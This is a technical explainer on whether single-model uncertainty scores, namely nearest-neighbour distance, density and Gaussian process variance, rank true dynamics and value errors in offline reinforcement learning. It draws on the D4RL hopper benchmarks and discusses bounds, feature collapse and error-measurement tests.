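# Do single-model uncertainty scores track true error? Measured correlations in offline reinforcement learning and robotics

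## What are single-model uncertainty scores, and what error should they predict?

A single-model uncertainty score is a number that estimates how unfamiliar an input is to a machine-learning model, using only that model or its training data. The usual alternative is an ensemble, in which engineers train several models on the same data and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. A single-model score takes less compute because it requires training and running only one network. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act in ways that earn reward, the agent could use such a score to decide when to stop or ask a person for help. This use assumes that the score is high where the agent's predictions are wrong, which researchers can test.

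### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a sequence of steps. At each step the agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a next state $s'$. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documentation describes a standard example, a flat, one-legged simulated robot with a torso, thigh, leg and foot. Its state is 11 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, three joint angles, and six velocities. An action is three torques, one for each joint. Every step earns 1 point for staying upright, plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps of 0.008 seconds. It ends early if the torso sinks to 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), which usually means that the robot is falling.

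A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, is the rule by which the agent picks actions. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. The value function is the return one should expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots \mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \text{then } \pi\,\right]$$

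Many agents train a neural network $\hat Q$ to estimate this function. Some also learn a dynamics model $\hat f(s,a)$, which predicts the next state. An agent with a dynamics model can practise without the robot by feeding each predicted state back into the model. The resulting imagined trajectory is called a model rollout.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent must learn the best policy it can from a fixed dataset of recorded transitions. Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, it can't correct its mistakes by trying actions in the environment. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give medical treatment as a case where this may be the only acceptable way to learn, because a partly trained policy should not be treating patients.

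A policy can outperform the behaviour in the dataset only by acting differently. The agent therefore needs predictions about actions missing from the dataset, and training doesn't guarantee that those predictions are accurate. Levine and colleagues call this mismatch distributional shift and illustrate its effect with a result on imitation learning. Suppose a policy learns from correct actions and errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those in its training data. Over $H$ steps, the best general bound on its number of mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$, because one mistake can lead it to states where it keeps making more. If it can collect new data along its own path, the bound improves to $H\epsilon$. With an error rate of one in a thousand over a 1,000-step episode, the first bound is 1,000 mistakes and the second is one.

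Now suppose the hopper's dataset covers only steady hopping, so the torso stays close to upright and the foot lands in much the same way each time. The dataset has no examples of what happens when the robot leans at 0.15 radians with its foot too far behind it. The dynamics model and the value network will still output numbers for that state, and those numbers look no different from the reliable ones.

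Most of the measurements on this problem use *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a set of public datasets for offline reinforcement learning. Each task pairs a dataset, typically of about a million steps, with a simulator. Fu and colleagues would have preferred real-world evaluation, but that requires either collecting more data on the real system or estimating a new policy's return from old data, a method they judged too unreliable. With the simulator, a researcher can also check a prediction against ground truth by placing the hopper in almost any state, applying an action and seeing what happens.

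For the hopper and two other simulated bodies, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, Fu and colleagues recorded policies of different quality. The "random" data come from an untrained policy, the "medium" data from a policy whose training they stopped early, and the "medium-replay" data from everything that policy experienced in training up to that point. The "medium-expert" data combine medium and expert runs. These sets differ a lot in how much of the state space they cover. Average run lengths, calculated from the dataset sizes listed in *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023), are about 973 steps in the hopper's expert data, 457 in the medium data and 197 in medium-replay. The hopper therefore rarely falls in the expert data, which are close to the steady-hopping case, but falls often in medium-replay. Researchers still test new methods on these datasets, as in *Decoupling Return-to-Go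 for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026).

### Lack of data and noise

Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a prediction's uncertainty that comes from the model having seen too little data. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, give a working test for it: it is high at an input the model has never seen, and it drops once that input joins the training set. Aleatoric uncertainty is the part that comes from noise in the outcome, and more data will not remove it. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, explain that even someone who knew the true probabilities could not say which outcome would occur. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a scale accurate to half a gram. Weighing more objects shows how large the scale's error is,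 but each weighing can still be off by up to half a gram.

The simulated hopper has almost no noise. Its documentation describes randomness only in the starting position and velocities, so the next state is effectively a fixed function of the current state and action. Better data or a better model could therefore remove nearly all of a dynamics model's error there. On a real robot, where feet slip and sensors are imperfect, some of the error also comes from noise.

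*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that epistemic uncertainty has no universally accepted definition. In one tradition, it means the spread of the functions that remain plausible given the data. In another, it means the extra loss of the actual predictor compared with a perfect one. Either quantity can be large when the other is small. A network too small for its task can be badly wrong with very little spread, and a predictor can be right by luck in a region where it has no data.

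### Three families of score

All three families below measure where a query $x=(s,a)$ lies relative to the training inputs. They can use either the raw inputs or features, which are the intermediate numbers a neural network computes from its input before the final layer.

The distance score is the mean distance from the query to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the dataset:

$$u_{\text{dist}}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x_i\in N_k(x)} d(x,x_i)$$

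Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use this form to estimate model error, but warn that plain Euclidean distance on the raw inputs is usually a bad choice for $d$. The hopper's torso, for example, can tilt only 0.2 radians either way before the episode ends, whereas its velocity readings can run from −10 to 10. Without rescaling, Euclidean distance mostly reflects differences in velocity, and a dangerous lean barely changes it. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *SUMO*, also include the predicted next state in the comparison, on the grounds that a dynamics model matters for where it predicts the robot will end up.

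The density score starts from a probability model $\hat p$ fitted to the training inputs, and is large where that model finds the query improbable:

$$u_{\text{dens}}(x)=-\log \hat p(x)$$

Mukhoti and colleagues fit a Gaussian distribution to an image classifier's features for each class of image. Robot data have no classes, so they would need a different density model. Density scores can be closely related to distance scores. The estimator behind SUMO sets the density at a point proportional to $1/R^D$, where $R$ is the distance to the $k$-th neighbour and $D$ is the number of dimensions. Its negative logarithm is $D\log R$ plus a constant, so this density score ranks queries in exactly the same order as the distance to the $k$-th neighbour. Other density models can rank them differently.

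The third family uses a Gaussian process (GP), a method that keeps a probability distribution over whole functions and narrows it as data arrive. A kernel $k(x,x')$ states how strongly the function's values at two inputs should go together, and it usually fades with distance. The score is the variance that remains at the query:

$$u_{\text{GP}}(x)=k(x,x)-\mathbf{k}_x^{\top}\left(K+\sigma_n^2 I\right)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_x$$

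Here $\mathbf{k}_x$ holds the kernel values between the query and each training input, $K$ holds those between the training inputs, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise variance. For a single noiseless training point at distance $d$ from the query and the common kernel $\exp(-d^2/2\ell^2)$, where $\ell$ is a length scale, the variance is $1-\exp(-d^2/\ell^2)$. This is zero at the training point, 0.63 one length scale away, and nearly 1 at three or more length scales. With the kernel fixed, the variance does not depend on the observed outcomes.

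Raw distances mean little for inputs such as images, so deep kernel learning places the GP on a network's features, using the kernel $k(g(x),g(x'))$ for a feature network $g$. An exact GP also needs computing time that grows with the cube of the number of data points, which rules it out for a million hopper transitions. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) reduce this computation by summarising the data in a small number of learned reference points. Their comparison with another method showed that the quality of the uncertainty depends on the approximation. When the other method replaced the kernel with a fixed set of random features, its uncertainty in a region without any data shrank to almost nothing as the training set grew from a thousand points to a million.

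### Feature collapse

A network learns to keep the information that helps it predict its training data, and it may discard the rest. Two inputs that are far apart can then have nearly the same features, a problem called feature collapse. This affects any uncertainty score computed on features, including distance, density and GP variance, because a novel input can look familiar. For example, a value network trained only on steady hopping may not learn to encode the hopper's torso tilt, which hardly varies in its data. A hopper about to topple may then get almost the same features as an upright one, and therefore a low uncertainty score.

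Van Amersfoort and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training objective of deep kernel learning, which contains a penalty that shrinks as the features of different training points line up. In a two-dimensional toy problem, an unconstrained network mapped the plane onto roughly a single line, and a point from an empty region landed on top of the training data. They also tested whether two deep-kernel methods could tell familiar photographs of objects from unfamiliar pictures of house numbers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one method scored 0.498 with an unconstrained network and 0.959 with a constrained one, while the other scored 0.876 and 0.958. The constrained and unconstrained networks also had different architectures, so the constraint may not explain all of the improvement.

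The constraint in question keeps distances between features within fixed multiples of the distances between inputs:

$$c_1\, d(x,x')\le \lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert \le c_2\, d(x,x')$$

The lower bound rules out collapse, and the upper bound keeps the features smooth. The common way to encourage both is spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer's weight matrix to limit how much it can stretch its input. It is applied to a network whose blocks add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. If each correction stretches distances by at most a factor $\alpha<1$, each block multiplies a distance by something between $1-\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$, as *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) sets out. Six blocks with $\alpha=0.5$ could therefore shrink a distance 64-fold or stretch it 11-fold, so the formal guarantee is loose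 even where the practical effect is good. Other remedies penalise the network during training when its features respond too little or too much to a change in the input. Jimenez and Katzfuss propose reading the features from an earlier layer, where collapse has not yet set in. None of these methods corrects a poor choice of input distance, such as one dominated by joint speed, because a network that preserves the distance also preserves its flaws.

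### The error a score should predict

Two errors matter to an agent of this kind. Dynamics error is the gap between the next state that the model predicts and the next state that the real system or simulator produces:

$$e_{\text{dyn}}(s,a)=\lVert \hat f(s,a)-s'\rVert$$

Value error is the gap between the estimated return and the true expected return of the same policy from the same state and action:

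$$e_{\text{val}}(s,a)=\lvert \hat Q(s,a)-Q^{\pi}(s,a)\rvert$$

Dynamics error and value error need not rise and fall together. Misjudging foot velocity in mid-hop may have no effect on the robot's return, while slightly misjudging tilt near the 0.2-radian limit can determine whether the episode continues. With a discount factor of 0.99, a hopper that stayed up indefinitely would collect about 100 points for being upright, and one that fell after ten steps would collect fewer than 10, so a tiny dynamics error can come with a very large value error.

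Rank correlation measures how consistently higher scores go with larger errors. It compares two orderings of many state-action pairs, one by score and one by true error, and expresses their agreement as one number. An agent that halts when its score passes a threshold relies on this agreement. If the orderings hardly agree, the agent will stop in some places where the error is small and continue in others where it is large.

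Much of the published support for these scores comes from out-of-distribution detection rather than from comparisons with error. Hofman and colleagues note that this is the most common way to judge epistemic uncertainty. It tests whether the score is higher on inputs from a foreign source than on familiar ones. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test on agents learning simple control tasks. A GP on learned features was very good at telling real states from pure random noise, and an ensemble was poor at it. This favours the single model, but pure noise is easy to spot, and the test did not measure whether the score could rank two plausible states by how wrong the agent was about each.

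The difference may matter in practice. In Hofman and colleagues' benchmark on photographs, a plain single network was highly competitive at setting aside the predictions most likely to be wrong, but ensembles and several other methods clearly beat it at detecting foreign images. Wizgall and colleagues tested the question more directly by generating artificial outcomes for 13 tabular datasets, so that they could calculate the true uncertainty and check 17 methods against it. A GP on spectrally normalised features was one of the two that came closest. Most of the others tracked the spread of plausible functions better than the predictor's expected loss, because they missed the predictor's systematic bias.

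## Why would distance, density or variance follow error, and when must it fail?

None of the three families of score uses information about whether the prediction at a query is right, so any link to error must come from an assumption, usually that the error cannot change much over a short distance. Under such assumptions, one can prove that the error stays below some multiple of the score. A stopping rule needs more than this bound, because the score must also rank states roughly by their error.

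### Distance

Let $e(x)$ be the dynamics error at a query $x=(s,a)$, and suppose that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance:

$$|e(x)-e(x')|\le L\,d(x,x')$$

The number $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the error, an upper limit on its slope. Taking $x'$ to be a training point $x_i$ and moving $e(x_i)$ to the other side gives

$$e(x)\le e(x_i)+L\,d(x,x_i)$$

If the model fits its training data almost perfectly, $e(x_i)$ is close to zero, and the error is at most $L$ times the distance to the nearest neighbour.

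This $L$ describes the error, not the robot's motion. If the true dynamics have slope at most $L_f$ and the model has slope at most $L_{\hat f}$, then $L$ is at most $L_f+L_{\hat f}$, but it can be far smaller. For example, if the truth is a line of slope 5 and the model is a line of slope 4.9, the slopes sum to 9.9, but the error grows by only 0.1 per unit of distance. A model that has learned the right trend can therefore stay accurate far from its data.

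*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) uses the bound to mark out a region where a robot can trust its model. The largest training error plus $L$ times the largest gap in the data limits the error everywhere in the region. In a one-dimensional example with a linear model on the interval from −1 to 2, $L$ is 0.1919 and the error limit is 0.1859. A planner can use this limit as a safety margin, but can't use it to identify which points in the region are worse, because it is the same at every point.

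Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients*, use distance as a penalty instead. Their planner searches for actions that earn a high reward under the learned model while staying near the data. The nearest neighbour can switch abruptly as a query moves, which makes this search harder, so they replace the minimum with a smooth version:

$$d_\sigma(x)^2=-\sigma^2\log\sum_i\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)+C$$

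Apart from the constant $C$, this approaches half the squared distance to the nearest neighbour as $\sigma$ shrinks. Writing $x_c$ for that neighbour, their proof gives

$$e(x)\le e(x_c)+\sqrt2\,L\sqrt{d_\sigma(x)^2+C_2}$$

where $C_2$ accounts for the smoothing. (The main text of the paper prints $\sqrt{2L}$, apparently a misprint.)

$L$ can't be known without the true dynamics, so Suh and colleagues propose estimating it from the data, using the slopes $|e(x_i)-e(x_j)|/\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$ between pairs of points. But a flexible network can push its error close to zero at every training point, which makes the slopes between those points close to zero too, however large the error is elsewhere. Transitions held out from training would give a fairer estimate, though they still can't reveal a steep region that the dataset doesn't cover.

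### Gaussian process variance

With a fixed kernel, a GP's prediction at a query is

$$\mu(x)=\mathbf{k}_x^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}$$

The formula for the GP variance, written $\sigma^2(x)$ from here on, does not include the vector $\mathbf{y}$ of observed targets, such as the hopper's torso tilt after each recorded step. If one GP is fitted to the next tilt and another to the next foot velocity, with the same inputs, kernel and noise setting, their variances are therefore identical at every query, even though foot velocity changes abruptly at each landing and tilt does not.

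The targets can still affect the variance through the choice of kernel. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) recommends choosing the kernel or its settings from the observed values, because otherwise the GP's error bars will generally have the wrong width. But an ordinary kernel has only a few settings, and they apply to the whole input space. A shorter length scale can reflect that the hopper's dynamics are rough overall, but not that the roughness is at landings. A kernel on learned features can stretch some regions more than others, which is one reason to try it on robot data.

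The link from variance to error runs through the kernel's function space. This is the family of functions that one can build by adding up copies of the kernel centred at different points, together with their limits. Each function $f$ in the family has a norm $\lVert f\rVert_k$, which is larger for functions that are bigger or more wiggly than the kernel favours. The value $f(x)$ is the inner product of $f$ with $k(\cdot,x)$. For noiseless data the GP's prediction is a weighted sum $\sum_i w_i f(x_i)$, so its error is also an inner product:

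$$f(x)-\mu(x)=\Big\langle f,\;k(\cdot,x)-\sum_i w_i\,k(\cdot,x_i)\Big\rangle$$

An inner product is never larger than the product of the two norms, and the norm of the right-hand term is $\sigma(x)$, so $|f(x)-\mu(x)|\le\lVert f\rVert_k\,\sigma(x)$. The standard deviation is the largest possible error at that query for any function of norm 1.

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, give a version for noisy data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, at every query,

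$$|f(x)-\mu(x)|\le\beta\,\sigma(x),\qquad \beta=B+R\sqrt{\log\det(K+\bar\lambda I)-2\log\delta}$$

Here $R$ measures the size of the noise, and $\bar\lambda$ is the larger of 1 and the noise variance set in the GP. The result assumes that $f$ belongs to the kernel's family and has norm at most $B$, that large noise values are no more common than under a Gaussian, and that the kernel is fixed in advance. Fiedler and colleagues concede that a good value for $B$ can be hard to find. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) adds that changing the kernel's settings changes the norm of the same function, so a valid $B$ can become invalid.

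Fiedler and colleagues also tested the bound on 50 artificial functions, drawing 10,000 noisy datasets of 50 points from each. With the right kernel, $\beta$ was between 4 and 5 and the bound held in every run. They then gave the GP a length scale of 0.5 for functions whose true length scale was 0.2, which made its prior too smooth. At $\delta=0.0001$, the bound failed more often than the theorem allows for 13 of the 50 functions. Using too short a length scale caused no such failures, because the family of functions for a short length scale contains the family for a longer one. A modified bound that allows for a wrong kernel held in every run, but its average width was about 95 in an experiment where the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5.

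The choice of $\beta$, which occupies much of this literature, does not affect ranking because $\beta$ multiplies every standard deviation by the same number. A more serious limitation is that the theorem covers only the GP's own prediction $\mu$. If an engineer uses GP variance to flag the errors of a separate neural network, the theorem does not bound those errors. Fitting the GP to the network's residuals would bring the network within the theorem's scope, provided the residuals form a function in the kernel's family.

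GP variance is also directly connected to distance. For a common class of kernels with smoothness $\alpha$, *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* proves that $\sigma(x)$ is at most a constant times $h^\alpha$ when $h$, the radius of the largest hole in the data around $x$, is small enough. These holes are large in high-dimensional spaces. A hopper query has 14 numbers, and an even grid of a million points in 14 dimensions has fewer than three points along each axis. Recorded hops fill only a thin part of this space, so the holes near them are smaller, but a falling robot soon leaves that part.

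### Density

The distance bound also applies to one kind of density model, which blurs every training point with Gaussian noise of width $\sigma$. Suh and colleagues show that the negative log-density of the blurred dataset, multiplied by $\sigma^2$, equals their smoothed squared distance plus a constant. Other density models don't have this identity, so a bound for them would require a separate argument.

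Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (GORMPO), supply the link as an assumption. Their penalty depends on the density $p$ of the action together with the next state:

$$u(s',a)=\tanh\big(\max(\tau-\log p(s',a),\,0)\big)$$

It is zero wherever the log-density is above a threshold $\tau$, and rises towards 1 as the density falls. They then assume that constants $C$ and $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ exist such that, for every state and action,

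$$d_{\mathcal F}\big(\hat T(s,a),T(s,a)\big)\le C\;\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T(s,a)}\big[u(s',a)\big]+\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$$

Here $\hat T$ and $T$ are the predicted and true distributions of the next state. The distance $d_{\mathcal F}$ is the largest gap between a function's average under $\hat T$ and its average under $T$, over all functions with values between −1 and 1.

Tumay and colleagues assume this inequality without measuring it. They argue that the model should be more accurate in dense regions because it has more training examples there. That is plausible when all regions are equally hard to learn. When they aren't, the model could predict a sparse region of free flight more accurately than a dense region of landings.

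The inequality can also be true without being informative, because the distance $d_{\mathcal F}$ never exceeds 2. Setting $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}=2$ therefore makes it hold for any score, even random numbers. In a simulator without noise, the true next state is a single point, so a model that predicts a Gaussian spread or a slightly different point is at distance 2 whether it misses by a millimetre or a metre. The assumption is informative only when $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is small, and getting a small value for an imperfect model of the hopper would require a different measure of error.

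The penalty is zero for every state above the threshold and already 0.995 for a state whose log-density is 3 below it, so it can hardly rank states at either end. The penalty is also computed from the next state the model predicts. If the model wrongly predicts that a toppling hopper will return to its usual upright pose, the predicted state looks familiar and the penalty is low.

### Value error

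*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) applies the distance argument to the value function $Q^*$ of the best possible policy. It assumes that $Q^*$ has slope at most $L^*$, that the learned $\hat Q$ has slope at most $\hat L$, and that the two differ by at most $\epsilon$ on the data. Going from the query to its nearest training point and back then gives

$$|\hat Q(x)-Q^*(x)|\le\epsilon+(L^*+\hat L)\,d(x,\mathcal D)$$

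where $d(x,\mathcal D)$ is the distance to that training point. The paper defends the slope assumptions by the structure of neural networks, and the small $\epsilon$ by the fact that the network trains on this data. The structure of a network limits the slope of $\hat Q$ but has no bearing on $Q^*$, which depends on the robot and the task. Nor does the training data contain true returns. A value network usually learns to match the observed reward plus its own estimate for the next state, and it can match that target closely while both are wrong.

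*Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Q-learning for Sample Efficient Experimentation* (2026) handles these self-made targets by proving the GP bound for a set of candidate value functions at once. Its proof that the error shrinks as data accumulate also requires the data to cover the state space, but offline data often don't.

True value functions can be much steeper than the dynamics behind them. *Residuals-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the slope of the value function to at most $L_c/(1-\gamma L_f)$, where $L_c$ is the slope of the one-step cost and $L_f$ that of the dynamics. With $\gamma=0.99$, the limit is about $2L_c$ if the dynamics halve small differences at each step, and $100L_c$ if they preserve them. If small differences grow by more than about 1 per cent per step, as they can when a robot topples, the formula gives no limit. The hopper's tilt limit even makes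 the value jump between almost identical tilt angles, so no finite $L$ can bound the slope there.

### Why a bound does not give a ranking

Suppose the model has no error at its training points and $L=10$. Point A is at distance 1 from the data, where the dynamics are smooth, and has an error of 0.1. Point B is at distance 0.2, close to a foot contact, and has an error of 2. Both errors satisfy the bound, which allows up to 10 at A and 2 at B. But the distance score is five times higher at A, even though the true error is 20 times larger at B.

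A stopping rule based on distance can't fix this. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent stops at A, where its model is accurate, and continues through B. Any threshold low enough to stop it at B also stops it at A. If the agent can tolerate an error of 0.5, the bound gives a safe threshold of $0.5/10=0.05$. But the steepest place in the whole space determines that threshold, so the agent stops earlier than necessary everywhere else.

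Guaranteeing that points farther from the data have larger errors also requires a lower limit on the error. Suppose that $\ell\,d\le e\le L\,d$ for some positive $\ell$. If one point is more than $L/\ell$ times as far from the data as another, its error must be larger, because its lower limit exceeds the other point's upper limit. In the example, $L/\ell$ is at least $10/0.1=100$, so the guarantee covers only pairs whose distances differ by more than a factor of 100.

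GP variance has the same gap between bound and error. The worst-case function for a given query is a bump centred there that vanishes at every training point. This function differs from query to query, but the robot has only one true dynamics function, so the model's error can be close to the bound at one query and far below it at another.

For some purposes, an uncertainty score only needs to bound the error. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) trains a policy inside a learned model and subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty score from the reward. Its theorem requires only that the score be at least as large as the model's error everywhere. A large enough constant would meet this requirement, but the guarantee would be weak, and the constant would not affect which policy ranks highest because it would subtract the same total from every policy's discounted return.

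A score can therefore have a valid guarantee without ranking errors. Good returns don't show that a score ranks errors well, either. When Yu and colleagues replaced their ensemble score with the model's true error, the average return rose from 6,418 to 7,092 on one HalfCheetah dataset but fell from 4,141 to 3,949 on a task that required the robot to jump. Suh and colleagues' distance penalty method scored higher than MOPO on seven of nine D4RL datasets, but the two methods also plan differently, so this doesn't show that distance ranked errors better than an ensemble.

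### When the ranking should hold

GP variance ranks error, on average, if the true function is a random draw from the GP itself. The error at each query is then Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, so its average size is about $0.8\,\sigma(x)$. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* assumes such a draw instead of a limit on the function's norm. This assumption is different rather than just stricter, because draws from the GP are rougher than the functions in the kernel's family, as *Make the most of what you have* (2025) illustrates.

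Even in this ideal case, single comparisons are noisy. If one query has twice the standard deviation of another and their errors are independent, the chance that it has the larger error is $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan 2$, or about 70 per cent. If each query's error combines 11 independent errors of equal scale, a rough stand-in for the hopper's state, the chance rises to about 98 per cent. Real errors in joint angles and velocities are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure would probably be lower.

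Away from this ideal case, the ranking should hold best when the error grows at a similar rate in every direction from the data. Contacts break this condition. Two nearly identical states can lead to different foot velocities if the foot touches the ground during the time step in only one of them. A simulator may soften the impact, which replaces the jump with a very steep slope. A function with a true jump lies outside the family of any continuous kernel, so the bound no longer applies. *Bayesian Quadrature* (2026) makes the corresponding point about estimating integrals, where the worst-case error may then be unrelated to the actual error. An overly smooth kernel makes the problem worse because smoother kernels tend to give smaller standard deviations, including near the contact.

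The opposite mistake, a high uncertainty score where the model is right, occurs when a network has learned a pattern that continues beyond its data. Yu and colleagues trained a model on data from a simulated cheetah running, then used it to train a policy to jump. In the real simulator, this policy earned 4,141 points, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded run, so the model must have been useful in states outside its training data. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that a distance penalty discourages such extrapolation even when it would work.

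A second requirement is a metric that matches the dynamics, so that equal distances mean roughly equal changes in what happens next. Irrelevant inputs weaken this match. If the hopper's state included how far it had travelled along a flat track, its distance from the data would grow as it ran, even though the physics stayed the same. Random inputs can also hide relevant changes. If the state included 20 useless, random sensor readings, each with a variance of 1, they would add about 40 to the squared distance between two independent states. A relevant change of 2 units would add only 4, raising the distance from about 6.3 to 6.6.

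Noise should also be even across the state space, at least if error is measured against the next state that actually occurs. A robot that often walks over loose gravel, for example, has plenty of data there, so its distance score and GP variance are low, but its foot still slips unpredictably. The standard GP formula uses one noise variance for all inputs, so it can't represent the higher noise on gravel. Suh and colleagues say they have not tested their method under this kind of noise.

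Finally, the model needs enough capacity to fit its data. The example of A and B set the error at the training points to zero, but a network that is too small may average hard and soft landings together and be wrong about both. The distance score does not reflect this error, because it is always zero at a recorded landing. Most methods missed this kind of systematic bias in the tests by Wizgall and colleagues. It is easier to correct than an unknown slope, because the term $e(x_i)$ in the distance bound is observable. An engineer can measure the model's error on held-out transitions near a query and add it to the score. The new score still comes from a single model, but it depends on measured error as well as the inputs.

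## How are true dynamics error and its agreement with a score measured?

To test whether a score ranks errors, a researcher needs a set of states and actions, the model's prediction for each, the true next state, and a statistic that compares how the scores and the errors are ordered. Each of these choices can change the result, and the choice of states probably matters most. A model trained on steady hopping will look accurate on more steady hopping, so a researcher would learn little about its score from that test.

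In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) designed two tests, Transfer and True Model-Based, that use less familiar states. They ran both on the HalfCheetah and Hopper datasets in D4RL. They compared only ensemble scores, but both tests work for any score.

### Transfer and True Model-Based

In Transfer, Lu and colleagues train an ensemble of seven dynamics models on one dataset, such as the hopper's medium data. They then run the models on transitions from another dataset for the same robot, such as the random data. The recording already contains the true next state $s'$, so the test needs no simulator. For each transition they compute the uncertainty score and the mean squared error of the predicted next state $\hat s'$:

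$$e=\frac{1}{D}\,\lVert \hat s'-s'\rVert^2$$

Here $D$ is the number of values in the state, which is 11 for the hopper and 17 for HalfCheetah.

An engineer could run the same test on a real robot with logs from two different controllers, though sensor noise would then affect the ground truth. Some pairs of D4RL datasets are more similar than their names suggest. For example, about half of the medium-expert data resembles the medium data. When a model is trained on the medium data and tested on the medium-expert data, much of a score's correlation with error can come from separating the familiar half from the other half, even if the score doesn't rank errors well within either.

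The recorded policies also had no incentive to exploit the model's errors, whereas a policy trained inside the model earns imagined reward wherever the model is too optimistic. True Model-Based tests the scores on the states that such a policy reaches.

Lu and colleagues start by training policies inside the learned model for 500 iterations, from four random seeds and with no penalty for uncertainty. They compare the return that the model predicts for each policy with the return that the policy earns in the real environment, and keep the five policies that the model overrates most. These policies generate rollouts in the model, and the researchers record every score at every step. They then replay the rollouts. For each step $t$, they load the imagined state $\hat s_t$ and the action $a_t$ into MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind these robots, and run it to get the true next state $f(\hat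 s_t,a_t)$. The error is

$$e_t=\frac{1}{D}\,\lVert \hat s_{t+1}-f(\hat s_t,a_t)\rVert^2$$

The simulator restarts from the imagined state at every step, so $e_t$ measures the error of a single prediction. If the simulator ran from the start of the rollout with the same actions and no restarts, the gap between its state and the imagined one at step 40 would include the effects of every earlier mistake. A score computed at step 40 doesn't account for those mistakes, so testing it against that gap would be unfair.

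Policies that exploit a model might all exploit the same flaw, which would give the test little variety. To check this, Lu and colleagues projected 10,000 imagined and 10,000 recorded state-action pairs for the hopper onto a plane. Some imagined pairs overlapped with the medium-replay data and others lay where the data were sparse. Overall, the imagined pairs looked about as diverse as the recorded ones.

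Still, these policies exploited the model and not the score. Training with an uncertainty penalty rewards an agent for reaching states where the model is too optimistic and the score is low. Neither test covers that case, so a good correlation in both does not guarantee that a score will still track true error once a policy trains against it.

Qiao and colleagues later reused the replay with 100 starting states and 100 imagined steps from each, which gave 10,000 transitions per dataset. They measured error as the length of the error vector instead of the mean square.

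### Replaying imagined states

MuJoCo needs a complete physical state to start from, but the states recorded in D4RL leave out the robot's horizontal position. Lu and colleagues set it to zero and found that this did not affect the simulator's predictions. That makes sense on a flat floor, but the missing value would matter on uneven ground.

Limits on the recorded velocities are a less obvious problem. The Farama Foundation's documentation for the hopper describes observed velocities as limited to between −10 and 10, and Gymnasium, the foundation's library of environments, applies the same limit to Walker2d. If a joint is really turning at 14 radians per second, the dataset records 10, and a simulator that starts from 10 will produce a different next state from the recorded one. Two different physical states can also look identical in the data, so the next state isn't quite a fixed function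 of the observed one. *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles* (2026) avoids this by logging the simulator's own velocities.

Imagined states may also be physically impossible. A learned model can, for example, predict a hopper whose foot is a few centimetres below the floor. Lu and colleagues found that the simulator could process almost any combination of state and action, but the result isn't necessarily meaningful. The simulator may push the buried foot out with a large contact force, and the recorded error then depends on how MuJoCo resolves an overlap that no real robot could have. Some researchers avoid such states. To estimate true returns, for instance, *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* resets the simulator only to states that an agent has visited.

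The exceptions Lu and colleagues met were states with very large values, which they handled by clipping the model's states to the range from −10 to 10. Some such limit is sensible because, according to MuJoCo's *Simulation* documentation, the simulator resets itself automatically when a value is invalid or too large. A replay that triggered a reset would continue from the robot's default pose, so the "true" next state would be unrelated to the query.

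However, clipping can create errors of its own. Suppose a model's rollout reaches a joint velocity of 14, and the model correctly predicts 13.5 for the next step. If the simulator starts from a clipped value of 10, it might return 9.7, which gives the model a squared error of about 14 on that joint for a correct prediction. This should be rare for the hopper, since its recorded velocities never leave the range and a model trained on them will seldom predict values outside it. It may be more common for HalfCheetah. Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* documentation mentions no limit on velocities, so values above 10 may be real. The false errors would also fall on extreme states, which tend to be far from the data, so they would probably make a distance score appear to track error better than it does.

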